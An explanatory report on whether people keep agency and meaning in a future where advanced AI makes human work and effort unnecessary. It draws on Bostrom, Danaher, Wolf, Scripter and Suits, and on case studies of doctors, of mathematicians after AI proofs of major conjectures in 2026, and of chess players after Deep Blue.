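# Whether personal agency and meaning survive in a future of abundance produced by advanced AI

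## What abundance would change, and what agency and meaning are

In discussions of advanced AI, abundance means that AI and machines produce enough that nobody has to work to meet material needs. Economists mostly ask whether abundance will come and who would share in it. Philosophers and psychologists ask whether people living in abundance could still run their own lives and do things that matter, and how much worse off they would be if they could not. Their questions arise only if the technology goes well, so this report assumes that people survive the arrival of advanced AI and that AI broadly does what they ask.

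Suppose a doctor has practised for twenty years, loves her work and is good at it. An AI system can now diagnose and treat patients better than she can, so her patients have switched to it. Her income is secure. She has her health, her friends and plenty of free time, and her former patients live longer than they would have under her care. In economic terms she has lost nothing, but she may still feel that she has lost what she cared about most, and it is hard to say what that is. Perhaps she misses being needed by her patients, using a hard-won skill every day, or having standing in the town. Perhaps she would have minded less if she had chosen to stop, or if anyone had asked her whether medicine should change in this way.

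Abundance in medicine is already close. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Microsoft had a diagnostic tool more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel et al., 2026), published in the medical journal JAMA, predicted that AI alone would soon perform the cognitive tasks of medicine better than doctors, including doctors who use AI. Physical procedures still need clinicians, as the medical reference service epocrates noted.

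Doctors dispute how much of their work this covers. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubted that anyone with chest pain wants a language model to treat them. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter grants that AI will learn to make sense of a messy real case, but expects patients to keep valuing much else that a doctor brings. If Wachter is right, doctors will keep part of their job for a long time.

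### How far redundancy could go

Abundance could mean that people need to work less, that they don't need paid work at all, or that effort of any kind has no practical use. An argument that holds for one of these situations often fails for another.

In rich countries the average working week fell from more than 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to under 40 today, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, though the 15-hour week that John Maynard Keynes forecast almost a century ago has not arrived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's explanation, in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), is that people took most of their extra productivity as consumption and only some of it as leisure. In *My talk at DeepMind* (2026), on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that AI will probably bring more leisure without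 mass unemployment, since many jobs will still require humans. In that world, a doctor might work only three days a week, but her patients would still need her on those days.

Paid work ends, or nearly ends, when machines do whatever anyone would pay a person to do, and do it better and more cheaply. This can happen even if people still want more. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht. Growth cannot satisfy both, because the biggest yacht is a positional good, one whose value depends on having more or better than others. But neither could get a bigger yacht by taking a job, because nobody would hire a person for work that a machine does better. So abundance meets material needs but leaves people competing for rank and, as The Economist points out, for land. Abundance also depends on how wealth is distributed, so a world where machines took every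 job and most people were poor would not be one of abundance.

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people who do not have jobs, distinguishes futures in which work is available but unnecessary from futures in which it is unavailable. The doctor could have the same amount of money in both, but only in the first could she choose to go on practising.

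A person without a job can still get fit, learn Italian, bring up a child or sit with a friend in trouble, and all of these require her own effort. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort serves no practical purpose, even for self-improvement. Hammerton (2024) describes two of Bostrom's illustrations in a review of the book. Tiny robots condition people's bodies while they sleep, so nobody needs exercise to be fit, and AI edits new knowledge and skills straight into the brain, so nobody needs to study. AI might also look after children better than their parents do. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and the loss of any practical need for effort "deep redundancy", and regards finding purpose after work as a relatively superficial problem compared with deep redundancy.

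Deep redundancy would require technology far more advanced than a system that diagnoses better than doctors, and Hammerton expects many readers to consider it a low priority for now. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) similarly complains that philosophers have written about automation in today's workplaces and in the distant future, but much less about the years between, when some people have lost their work and many others still have theirs. Conclusions about the post-instrumental condition may not hold for those years, because some people will still need help that a person can give.

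### Three things called agency

"Agency" covers three things that the doctor might lose, and she could lose any one and keep the others. Personal control means choosing how one's life goes, from real alternatives. Efficacy means that one's effort makes a difference to a result that matters. A shared say means having some influence over the direction of one's society or of humanity.

The doctor whose patients have left her has lost efficacy. She still chooses where to live and how to spend her days, and she votes on how the hospitals should run, but nothing she does helps a patient. Suppose instead that the government posts her to a remote clinic that the machines do not reach, and forbids her to leave. She saves lives every week and can still vote, but she has lost personal control. Or suppose that she practises happily in a town she chose, among patients who need her, while a small group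 of officials and their AI advisers decide every public question, and decide it well. She runs her own life and her work helps people, but she has no part in deciding what sort of society her children will live in.

Other writers divide these ideas differently, so their terms can mislead. Marinescu's *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* summarises the threats to human flourishing that the philosopher John Danaher listed in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). Danaher's "severance problem" is a loss of efficacy, in which AI cuts the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, and so reduces their sense of achievement. His "agency problem" is also mostly a loss of efficacy, in which people lose the chance to contribute something of value to others or to exercise their virtues. The "autonomy problem" concerns personal control, because AI manipulates people and filters the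 options they see. Danaher also worries that AI will make the world harder to understand. That would weaken people's shared say even if everyone kept the vote, because people can hardly steer a society whose workings they cannot follow.

Personal control can shrink without anybody taking a choice away. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that spouses who live on a partner's income find it harder to leave an unhappy relationship. Someone whose whole income comes from a single state or company that owns the machines is in a similar position, because she has a wide range of choices only as long as the provider keeps paying.

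### Meaning and happiness

Meaning is what makes a life or an activity significant and worth caring about, as distinct from pleasant. The philosopher Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007) uses the examples of visiting a brother in hospital when he is irritable and in pain, and staying up all night to sew a daughter's Halloween costume. Neither is good for the person who does it, and no duty requires the costume's butterfly wings to be exactly right. Wolf argues that people do such things out of love, and that a life open to reasons of that kind can have a value distinct from both happiness and morality. Pleasure can also come without fulfilment, as on a roller coaster, while writing a book or caring for a sick friend may be fulfilling but very stressful.

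Life satisfaction and meaning also diverge in survey data. The economist Betsey Stevenson found that people in richer countries report more satisfaction with their lives but are less likely to say that life has meaning or purpose. This is a correlation across countries, and something other than income may explain it. Still, it suggests that researchers could find high life satisfaction in an abundant society and miss the doctor's loss.

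Philosophers disagree about where meaning comes from, and the answer affects how much abundance threatens it. Some hold that the greatest meaning requires God or a soul, a position the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) calls supernaturalism. On this view, a machine that outdoes doctors may leave the main source of meaning untouched. A survey chapter, *Objectivism, Hybridism, and Subjectivism about Meaning in life*, defines the other accounts. On a subjective account, someone only needs to care about a part of her life in a suitable way for that part to give her life meaning. On an objective account, it can do so even if she does not care about it. On a hybrid account, meaning depends on both her caring and the objective value of what she cares about.

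If the subjective account is right, the doctor needs only a new passion. Wolf, whose hybrid account is the standard one, tests that answer with the case of Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone uphill forever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined the gods taking pity on him and giving him a substance that makes him love stone-rolling above everything else. Taylor thought this would turn a dreadful existence into a very good one. Wolf disagrees. She argues that nothing ever comes of the rolling, and that a Sisyphus who finds it fulfilling must either see something in it that isn't there or have lost the ability to notice how dull it is.

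Objective value alone is not enough for meaning either. If Sisyphus's rolling stone frightened vultures away from a nearby community, but he neither knew nor cared, it is hard to see how that would make his life more meaningful. Wolf concludes that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness".

Wolf adds that a person must engage actively with what she loves, not just recognise its value from a distance. Stephen Macedo's introduction to the 2010 book of the lectures, also called *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, gives the condition as being "able to do something about it or with it". Whether people could still meet this condition under abundance depends on how demanding it is. According to the lectures, a person can meet it by creating the valuable thing, protecting it, promoting it, honouring it, or affirming it in some other active way. A doctor who can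 no longer improve anyone's treatment can still study medicine and honour it. Wolf also counts philosophy and basketball as having the right kind of value, so an activity doesn't have to be useful to qualify.

Thaddeus Metz, another philosopher of meaning, sets a stricter condition. As Hammerton explains, Metz requires a life to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that life in a post-instrumental world would fail this condition, but replies that loving and appreciating the good may be enough.

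### What makes work meaningful

Many people tie meaning to jobs. In a recent American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% of respondents said that people need jobs in order to have purpose and dignity. Danaher takes the other side, in a passage that Scripter quotes. The goods of work besides pay are excellence, social contribution, community and status, and nothing restricts them to paid employment. People already find them in hobbies and voluntary work, and would find more of them there if their jobs left them the time. (Psychologists add benefits such as a structure to the day.)

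Danaher's argument works better for some of these goods than for others. The doctor could join an orchestra and find company, a skill to perfect and the respect of other players. Contribution is harder to replace, because she would not easily find a hobby that helps people as much as keeping them alive did.

Scripter objects on different grounds, arguing that meaning grows out of a person's particular history. Someone who has spent twenty years becoming a doctor cannot trade that life for another, even one that is just as good. The loss may remain even if new sources of meaning arrive. This seems right about people whom AI overtakes in mid-career. The objection is weaker for their grandchildren, who may never build a life around a profession.

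Work can also lose its meaning for people who keep their jobs. Danaher and Sven Nyholm described "achievement gaps", which occur when a worker no longer plays a crucial part in producing a valuable result. For example, a doctor who signs off diagnoses that a machine has already got right keeps her salary, title and colleagues but loses much of her efficacy. The idea of achievement gaps has its critics.

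Marinescu doubts that the task itself matters so much, and gives the example of Hirayama, who cleans public toilets in Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*. Hirayama works with care, takes pleasure in small things and helps strangers without thanks. Marinescu thinks this attitude makes his life meaningful, and that the particular job is unimportant. But the toilets are clean because Hirayama cleaned them, and people use them. The example would be a harder test of Marinescu's view if a machine had already done the job better.

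The largest question is what people like the doctor would lose at each stage of redundancy, and whether anything could make up for it. Not everyone would mind the loss, so the question is also political. Groups that want AI to do everything would share a world with groups that want human effort to keep mattering, and a compromise between them might protect some kinds of agency but not others. People could also make human agency itself a goal for AI systems and institutions, though it is unclear what life would be like if they succeeded.

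## The view that abundance takes the point out of effort

Many people want to do good things themselves and would not be content just to see them happen. A scientist wants to make the discovery, and a doctor wants to save the patient. Gervet's *Does meaning require authorship?* uses both examples to explain the fear that, with powerful AI, what people do will stop mattering even if they still have things to do, and they will become the audience of history instead of its authors.

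Set out as an argument, the view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of the meaning in people's lives requires that their own effort make a difference to a result that matters.
2. In the post-instrumental condition, nobody's effort makes such a difference.
3. So in the post-instrumental condition, people lose that meaning.

Someone who accepts this view can still expect life in abundance to be happy, and even meaningful in other ways. A doctor whose patients have switched to an AI system may love her family and enjoy her garden, but she has lost the meaning she found in curing patients. Whether anything else could make up for that loss is a separate question.

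### Severance and the achievement gap

John Danaher's severance problem is the best-known version of the worry. Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, welcomes the end of paid work and hopes people would then do whatever they most want. But he thinks it naive to expect automation to stop at the jobs people dislike. Machines good enough to end most employment would also be good at scientific discovery and relieving suffering, which are among the most satisfying things people do. Even machines that only helped with these activities might make them so easy as to "sever the connection between human activity and the goods" it aims at. Danaher calls this a paradox, because the automation that frees people from work may also spoil what they hoped to do with their freedom.

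He had earlier proposed that people keep up with the machines by using technology to extend their own abilities. By 2019 he doubted this plan, because the technology might come too late or never, and if it did work, it might return people to the world of work that he wants them to escape. He turned instead to a life built around games, where the result is never the main reason for playing.

Severance can also happen to people who keep their jobs. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) lists four things that affect how much of an achievement something is: how valuable the result is, how much it was due to the person rather than luck, how much she put into it, and whether she acted voluntarily. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket has not achieved her wealth, because she won by luck. Effort usually adds to an achievement but is not essential, since an opera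 that Mozart wrote easily may still be a great achievement.

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation tends to reduce the first three. Workers who maintain the machines become like a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but do not play in it. An Amazon warehouse worker follows a route that an algorithm has planned, and has no reason to think about a better one. People who direct the machines keep more of the achievement, but few workers get such jobs, and even they can lose some of it. For example, the designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not work out its winning moves.

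Labour-saving technology often creates new demands. An Uber driver no longer has to look for passengers, but she may drive longer hours to earn a decent wage and work harder to please the people who rate her. Danaher and Nyholm argue that the extra hours may only show that the job has got worse, and that more effort on a less valuable task does not restore the achievement the worker has lost.

Each of their examples is convincing, but the examples don't show how much achievement people lose overall. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter separates the weak claim that automation may open some gaps from the strong claim that people end up with fewer chances of achievement on balance. Supporting the strong claim would require counting the new things people can do with AI as well as the things they no longer do. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher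 and Nyholm, accepts that automation threatens achievement at work but argues that the idea of a "gap" is ambiguous. Neither criticism helps much in the post-instrumental condition, where machines would do the new tasks better too.

### Must the effort be necessary?

The first premise is ambiguous, because a person can make a difference in two ways. She can cause a result, or she can make things go better than they would have gone without her. Suppose two good doctors are on duty and one of them cures a patient. She caused his recovery, but he would have recovered just as well under her colleague.

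If meaning requires only that people cause good results, the second premise is false. Someone in the post-instrumental condition can still cook dinner for his friends, and the dinner will be his doing even if a machine would have cooked a better one. Danaher and Nyholm's own account of achievement requires a significant causal role, but does not address whether anyone else could have played it. If meaning requires that things go better because of one's effort, the second premise is much more plausible, but the first is less so. Many doctors, teachers and bus drivers know that their employer could replace them within a month, but do not conclude that their work is meaningless.

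A defender of the argument can answer that human replacements are scarce. When one doctor treats a patient, her colleague is free to see the next one, so the hospital needs both. A machine that could treat everyone at once would change this. If the doctor insisted on treating a patient herself, she would still cause his recovery, but he would take a needless risk so that she could feel useful. A doctor who cared most about her patients would step aside. This does not apply to the man cooking dinner, whose friends may prefer his food because he made it. So the first premise is most plausible for work whose sole purpose is to help someone who only wants the best help available.

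Discovery is a harder case. Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, compares the mathematicians Akshay Venkatesh and Terence Tao to the polar explorers Amundsen and Scott. The argument is that nobody can be the first to find what has already been found, so if machines make every discovery, lives devoted to discovery will no longer be possible. Lederman finds this argument tempting but rejects it. He thinks discoveries matter because of what follows from them, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem, rather than because someone got there first. Alexander Fleming's work on penicillin, for example, mattered because it saved a great many people.

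This is a good answer to someone who only wanted to be first, but it is less help to someone who wanted to make a discovery that saves lives, as Fleming's did. A person who works out for herself how a drug kills bacteria, years after a machine did, may have the joy and the understanding, but she will not save anybody. So on Lederman's account of what matters, machines could still take away one of the things that make a discoverer's life worthwhile.

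### How much effort would become pointless?

Bostrom's cases in *Deep Utopia* are meant to show that the second premise applies well beyond paid work. They include exercise, study and shopping, and cover much of what people expect to do after their jobs have gone. If an AI could predict a shopper's tastes better than she could, spending an afternoon looking for a coat would take her longer than letting the AI choose, and she would end up with a slightly worse coat.

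People could still run, read or browse. Someone who runs because she loves running would lose nothing. But most people have mixed motives, and the practical ones are often what get them out running on a wet morning. In Bostrom's cases, only the pleasure remains, and some people may find that it is not enough to get them going.

Raising children is the most disturbing case and also the one where the premise is weakest. A daughter may want her father in particular to read to her, so his effort makes a difference that no machine could make, even one that reads better. But bringing up a child also involves keeping her safe, teaching her and staying patient at three in the morning. If machines did all of this better, he would face the same problem as the doctor, because to go on doing it himself he would have to accept that his daughter was slightly worse off.

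Bostrom looks for other exceptions, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* discusses them. In one, a person commits to being sad unless somebody else climbs Everest, so that the climber makes a difference. The reviewer finds this gimmicky. Religious observance and promises to the dead are more natural examples. A robot cannot fast on Yom Kippur on someone's behalf, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it. The reviewer adds politics, since people would still have to settle questions such as whether anyone may climb a mountain where machines are forbidden to rescue them.

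The exceptions show that the second premise is too strong. A person's effort would still make a difference where somebody wanted that particular person to act, or where people had to decide something for themselves. A narrower premise survives these exceptions, namely that in the post-instrumental condition nobody would need human effort to cure the sick, feed the hungry, build houses or find out how the world works. The narrower premise still covers a large part of what people now do for one another.

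The reviewer also points out that even now most people are not changing society and are just getting by. This may comfort people who never hoped to make history, but it overlooks how many of them are useful on a small scale. If a school cook and her colleagues stayed at home, three hundred children would go without lunch. If machines made the lunches, she might lose as much as the scientist.

### Could other activities make up for the loss?

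The usual reply, which Danaher also gives, is that people can find the goods of work elsewhere. Scripter collects several other versions. Mark Coeckelbergh remarks that if jobs were the only thing of value, societies should encourage smoking and obesity, because illness creates jobs. Daniel Susskind thinks that people find meaning in work largely because they spend most of their lives doing it, and that without jobs they might find it in whatever they did instead.

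Scripter accepts that the link between work and meaning depends on time and place. He argues that this weakens the reply, because the people who will lose their jobs have lived in a society built around work and have built their own lives around particular jobs.

Scripter's argument depends on a distinction between thin and thick accounts of meaning. On a thin account, an activity has meaning for someone if she has the right attitude to it now, for instance because it satisfies her desires. On a thick account, its meaning comes from a relation to it that she has developed over her life. For the thick account, Scripter draws on Bernard Williams's idea of a "ground project", an undertaking so closely tied to someone's existence that it gives her a reason to go on living. He also uses the idea of a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself, such as "doctor" or "mother".

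Scripter gives the example of long-haul truck drivers who lose their jobs to self-driving trucks. Suppose one of them identifies with life on the road, and then finds another occupation with good company and a skill to master. He has replaced what he lost on a thin account, but not on a thick one, because the new occupation has no place in the life he has lived. It may acquire one with time, though he cannot make this happen by deciding to care. A good source of meaning can therefore be out of reach for a particular person, which Scripter calls the accessibility problem.

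Speed and scale make the problem worse. Scripter uses "meaning whack" for the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life, and "meaning wipe" for the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role. A doctor who loses her post can look for work at another hospital, but if machines take over medicine within five years, she has to become something other than a doctor while her colleagues are trying to do the same. She may also lose the means to contribute in other ways. Scripter cites Kim and Scheller-Wolf, who argue that employment gives people organisations and equipment that let them do much more for society than they could alone.

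Scripter explains well why a replacement might fail, but not how often it does. He allows that some people adapt easily, and retirement and career changes suggest that many can. He also limits his claim to the transition to a world without work. The problem he describes fades with each new generation, whereas Danaher's severance problem gets worse as machines take over more activities. A slower transition might therefore help a great deal with Scripter's problem but only postpone Danaher's.

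A loss of this kind can also be worth bearing. A nurse who had spent her life caring for polio patients lost her specialty when the vaccine came, but delaying the vaccine until she retired would have been absurd. The leaders of AI companies often similarly cite cures as a benefit that outweighs nearly everything else.

In the essay *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) argues that this appeal misses what people are afraid of. In an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% said they were worried about AI causing job losses, the most common fear in every state. Teslo thinks this fear is only partly about money, since jobs also give people agency, status, belonging and a sense of control over their lives. She cites another poll in which Americans overwhelmingly preferred creating well-paid jobs to providing income support as a response to AI. She says that answering such fears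 with a cure for cancer treats people as if they had only material needs.

Teslo has a background in biology and considers curing disease a noble mission, but she says that a vague promise of cures is not worth having if it requires a "permanent deprecation of most humans' existence". She does not try to establish whether the world faces such a choice.

The polls fit Teslo's reading but also fit others. People may prefer jobs to income support because they expect a government to cut the support later, which is a worry about money and personal control more than about efficacy. Her comparison is also easier to accept for someone in good health. Cancer takes away people's control over their lives and their power to do things for others, so a cure protects agency too. Her claim that cures would not remove the other loss is more convincing. The doctor is glad that her patients are living longer,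 but that doesn't give her anything to do.

### Mathematicians after the AI proofs

Mathematicians are now going through a version of this. They still have salaries and students, and nobody has stopped them from proving theorems, but AI has begun to answer the questions they most wanted to answer. In *The summer AI ate math*, Howlett (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as saying that mathematicians may be "the canary in the coal mine" for many other professions.

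In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing idea in algebra. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each, and in October it released hundreds of further results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that many considered the greatest open problem in mathematics. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a central problem about the limits of computation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported this in a post called *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

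The Riemann proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). There was also a draft in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to 250,000 pages of what Alpöge considered slop, and he didn't publish it (Cutts, 2026, *AI is turning math into a science*). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

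Aaronson has described his own loss in almost the same words as the first premise. He wrote in September that he does not expect ever again to "prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him alongside other reactions of grief, confusion and fear. In *Why are we even doing all this?* (2026), the theoretical physicist Rikab Gambhir sarcastically congratulates OpenAI on fulfilling every academic's childhood dream of a list of 700 obscure facts that nobody can understand.

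Most of those who see a reason to go on doing mathematics say that theorems were never its purpose. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, takes as his motto the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". Bessis once announced his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide, left research without writing out the proof, and realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone else's incentive to write it up. If he is right, competition for credit was hindering understanding long before AI was involved.

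Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, told the congress in July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". In the passages of the lecture that McBurnett quotes, he proposes caring less about who proves a result first and more about digesting it, which means explaining it, checking it and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". But in a later interview he said that there had been something romantic about the heroic age of mathematics, and that "some things are being lost".

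The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, where they would reserve the word "proof" for something that people can share and that gives them insight. Their definition describes something that many mathematicians wanted and still do not have, though the Riemann hypothesis is no less proved, since the computer has checked it.

For now, people still have plenty to do. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's October papers could put them to many new uses. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the field, unless people are happy to leave that to AI models too. If models learn to explain a proof and find its best form, they will take over digestion as well as discovery, and mathematicians will no longer be needed even for the task they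 had retreated to.

Even then mathematicians would keep more than the doctor would. A patient wants to be well and doesn't mind who cures him, but a person who wants to understand the Riemann hypothesis has to understand it herself. Her effort would still make a difference to what she understands, at least until the technology in Bostrom's example could put the understanding directly into her mind. But she could no longer think that other people were waiting for her to find the answer. How bad that loss is depends on why she became a mathematician, which Tao and Aaronson are both asking their colleagues to think about.

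In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that asking only what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and that they should also ask what they want to happen. In Aaronson's summary, people can still decide which mathematics is interesting and worth doing. Braverman's argument supports a shared say for mathematicians more than it supports their efficacy, since they could decide where the field should go even if machines did all the proving.

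The Association for Human Mathematics made the same claim more angrily, condemning OpenAI's October release with the sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson agrees that mathematicians should press the AI companies to behave better, but he thought the sentence deserved the mockery it got, and imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had requested all those new identities. Aaronson has a point about ownership, since nobody needs permission to prove a theorem. But Ramanujan still left Hardy with theorems to prove, and a company that can answer hundreds of open questions in a day has far more influence over what remains for everyone else.

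Students have the most to decide. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) advises them to keep learning mathematics in the established ways, to share ideas with other people, and to organise with their fellow students over the politics of their labour. Ken Ono, who left academia for an AI start-up, spoke more bluntly to about 150 students and academics in Berkeley two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He warned the students that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed, and the audience was so angry that they interrupted every slide. Many of the students had already spent years learning to prove theorems, so Scripter's argument applies to them as much as to Tao or Aaronson, although, unlike those two, they may never get to prove a theorem that anybody was waiting for.

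## The view that life stays meaningful when effort is not needed

A student who will never prove a theorem anyone needs can still spend a Sunday on a hard problem, sing in a choir and look after her mother. Optimists about abundance think a life of such activities could be meaningful, or at least so good in other ways that she would not miss the life she had planned. Some base this view on challenges that people set themselves, others on relationships. Hedonists, who believe that how well a life goes depends only on how pleasant it feels, doubt that she would lose anything as long as she enjoyed herself.

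### Bostrom's five sources of value

Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. If nobody had to earn a living or keep fit, something else would have to give people's lives structure. The Independent reported that *Deep Utopia* offers "five rings of defence" against futility.

In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom said that people dismiss pleasure too easily, that it "might ultimately be the most important single thing", and that critics might change their minds if they sampled what a mature technology could offer. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten imagines someone walking through the woods at sunrise with the joy she felt at her first child's birth and the excitement Einstein felt on first glimpsing relativity. Pleasure of this sort doesn't restore any form of agency, because although a person with personal control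 could choose it, nothing would depend on her afterward.

Bostrom then adds "experience texture", meaning the content of an experience as distinct from how good it feels. People could get their pleasure from contemplating beauty or understanding truths, as the blessed do in some traditional accounts of heaven. A mathematician absorbed in a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be engaged with something valuable, which matters on Wolf's account of meaning. But she would not have regained any efficacy, because the proof would be just as good without her.

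Someone who lived for centuries might also run out of profound things to understand. Bostrom thinks simpler pleasures would last better. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea, on a person's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier.

People drink tea, walk a dog or play the piano for the sake of the activity itself. They exercise personal control in doing so, because they fill the day as they like. Such activities give efficacy only in a weak sense, since the walk would not happen without the walker but nothing else depends on it.

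People who want something to aim at can give themselves an artificial purpose. A golfer's goal is to get a ball into 18 holes using a club, even though she could carry it to each hole and drop it in. When effort is no longer needed, people could likewise adopt goals that include doing without AI help. Success would then depend on their own efforts, as it does in golf, though it is less clear that success would matter.

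Ties to other people and to traditions can also require a particular person to act, as climbing Everest or fasting on Yom Kippur does, and no machine can do it for her. Bostrom admits that the simplest examples are a bit hokey, but he thinks subtler ones are common. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, adds that a couple might be disappointed by an excellent wedding speech written by an AI because their friend had put no thought into it.

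Only this one of the five sources fully restores efficacy, because the result matters to somebody else and depends on a particular person. But it lasts only as long as other people still want that person. A friend told Greenberg that she still preferred to talk about her problems with him rather than with an AI, but that this was not true of all her friends. Bostrom thinks that AI companions may become very good company, and that a generation raised with them might regard a preference for humans as a hang-up.

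He also expects people to discover "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these to stars, which sunlight hides during the day. If nobody had to fight disease or injustice, people could attend to subtler reasons for acting. This explains well why they might care more about quiet values than they do now. But stars don't get brighter at night, they only become easier to see. Quiet values could likewise fill people's attention without being worth as much as the urgent ones they replaced.

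None of the five sources gives people a shared say in how they are governed. People could walk their dogs, play golf and keep their festivals under rulers they had no way to influence. Bostrom deliberately sets aside who would govern a solved world so that he can ask what life there would be like. His answers also assume that people control their own lives, since an artificial purpose that somebody else imposed would just be a chore.

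### A utopia of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits had already put artificial purpose at the centre of utopia. In *The Grasshopper*, a dialogue first published in 1978, Suits (2005) defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his longer definition, a player aims at some state of affairs, uses only the means that the rules permit, follows rules that forbid more efficient means, and accepts those rules just because they make the activity possible. A chess player, for example, could reach checkmate fastest by putting the pieces wherever she wants, but she accepts the rules against this because without them she would not be playing chess.

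Suits imagines a Utopia without scarcity of any kind, including moral, scientific and erotic scarcity. He argues that even art, love and friendship would disappear from it, because they depend on people lacking something. Games would remain, and they would require enough effort to make life worth living. One of his utopians wants to do science although the computers already hold all the answers. Suits compares him to someone solving a crossword who refuses to look at the solution. On that account, a mathematician who worked out for herself a theorem that a machine had already proved would be playing a game.

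Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, found a contradiction in Suits's idea of a Utopia where people play games. Suits defines efficiency as using as little as possible of a limited resource, but no resource is limited in his Utopia, so no rule there could make a player less efficient. His definition of a game requires such rules, so nobody there could play one.

Suits gave a possible answer in a sequel published after his death, where he wrote that games create their own scarcities. A card game, for example, restricts its players to 52 cards even in a world with plenty of cards. Erspamer and Ridge ask which goal this scarcity makes harder to reach. If the goal is to get a ball into a hole, utopians have unlimited means, including supercomputers that could transport the ball there instantly. If the goal is to win, the rules do not forbid a quicker way of winning,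 because someone who breaks the rules has not won.

They suggest revising Suits's definition along the lines of the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who drops efficiency and says that players accept the rules because they value the difficulty. A hole in one from a long way off is hard even for someone with unlimited golf balls. Hurka's version does not easily cover some children's games, which are not difficult, but it does allow utopians to play. The contradiction therefore damages Suits's definition more than his hope. His claim that *only* games would be worthwhile is much weaker. It requires friendship to depend on scarcity, yet the couple who want their friend to write the wedding speech already have everything else they need.

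Danaher also defends a utopia of games as his answer to the severance problem. People who play games can still master a skill, show courage or generosity, and make friends, even when a machine gets better results. But he escapes the problem by giving up the importance of the result, which is the part of efficacy that machines threaten.

Another doubt is whether games could fill a very long life. People might tire of games like today's, and nobody alive now could tell whether completely different ones would be worth having. However, existing games have lasted surprisingly well. Chess is about 1,500 years old, and *The Board Report* (2026), a quarterly report from the playing site Chess.com, quotes a member who learned it at 14 and was still passionate about it when about to turn 85. Seventy years of interest doesn't show that a game could fill an endless life, but abundance would not necessarily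 make people immortal.

### Chess after the machines

Chess players have lived with superior machines for almost three decades. In May 1997, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov was so surprised by its play that he suspected a rival grandmaster of helping it. Burke (2026) observes in *What if Everything Goes Right?* that players now cheat by secretly getting help from a computer.

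People play more online chess than ever. *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026) reports that Chess.com had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and has more than 277 million now. Its users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day. Daily use is a better guide than registrations because many accounts are dormant. An average of 9.7 million people used the site each day in the first quarter, nearly 18% more than a year before. They played each other as well as software. In *State of Chess*, the company counted 23,035,551 games between two human players on 17 February.

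Averre attributes the boom to the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and the spread of smartphones. So the figures show only that strong machines have not put people off chess, not that they make it more attractive.

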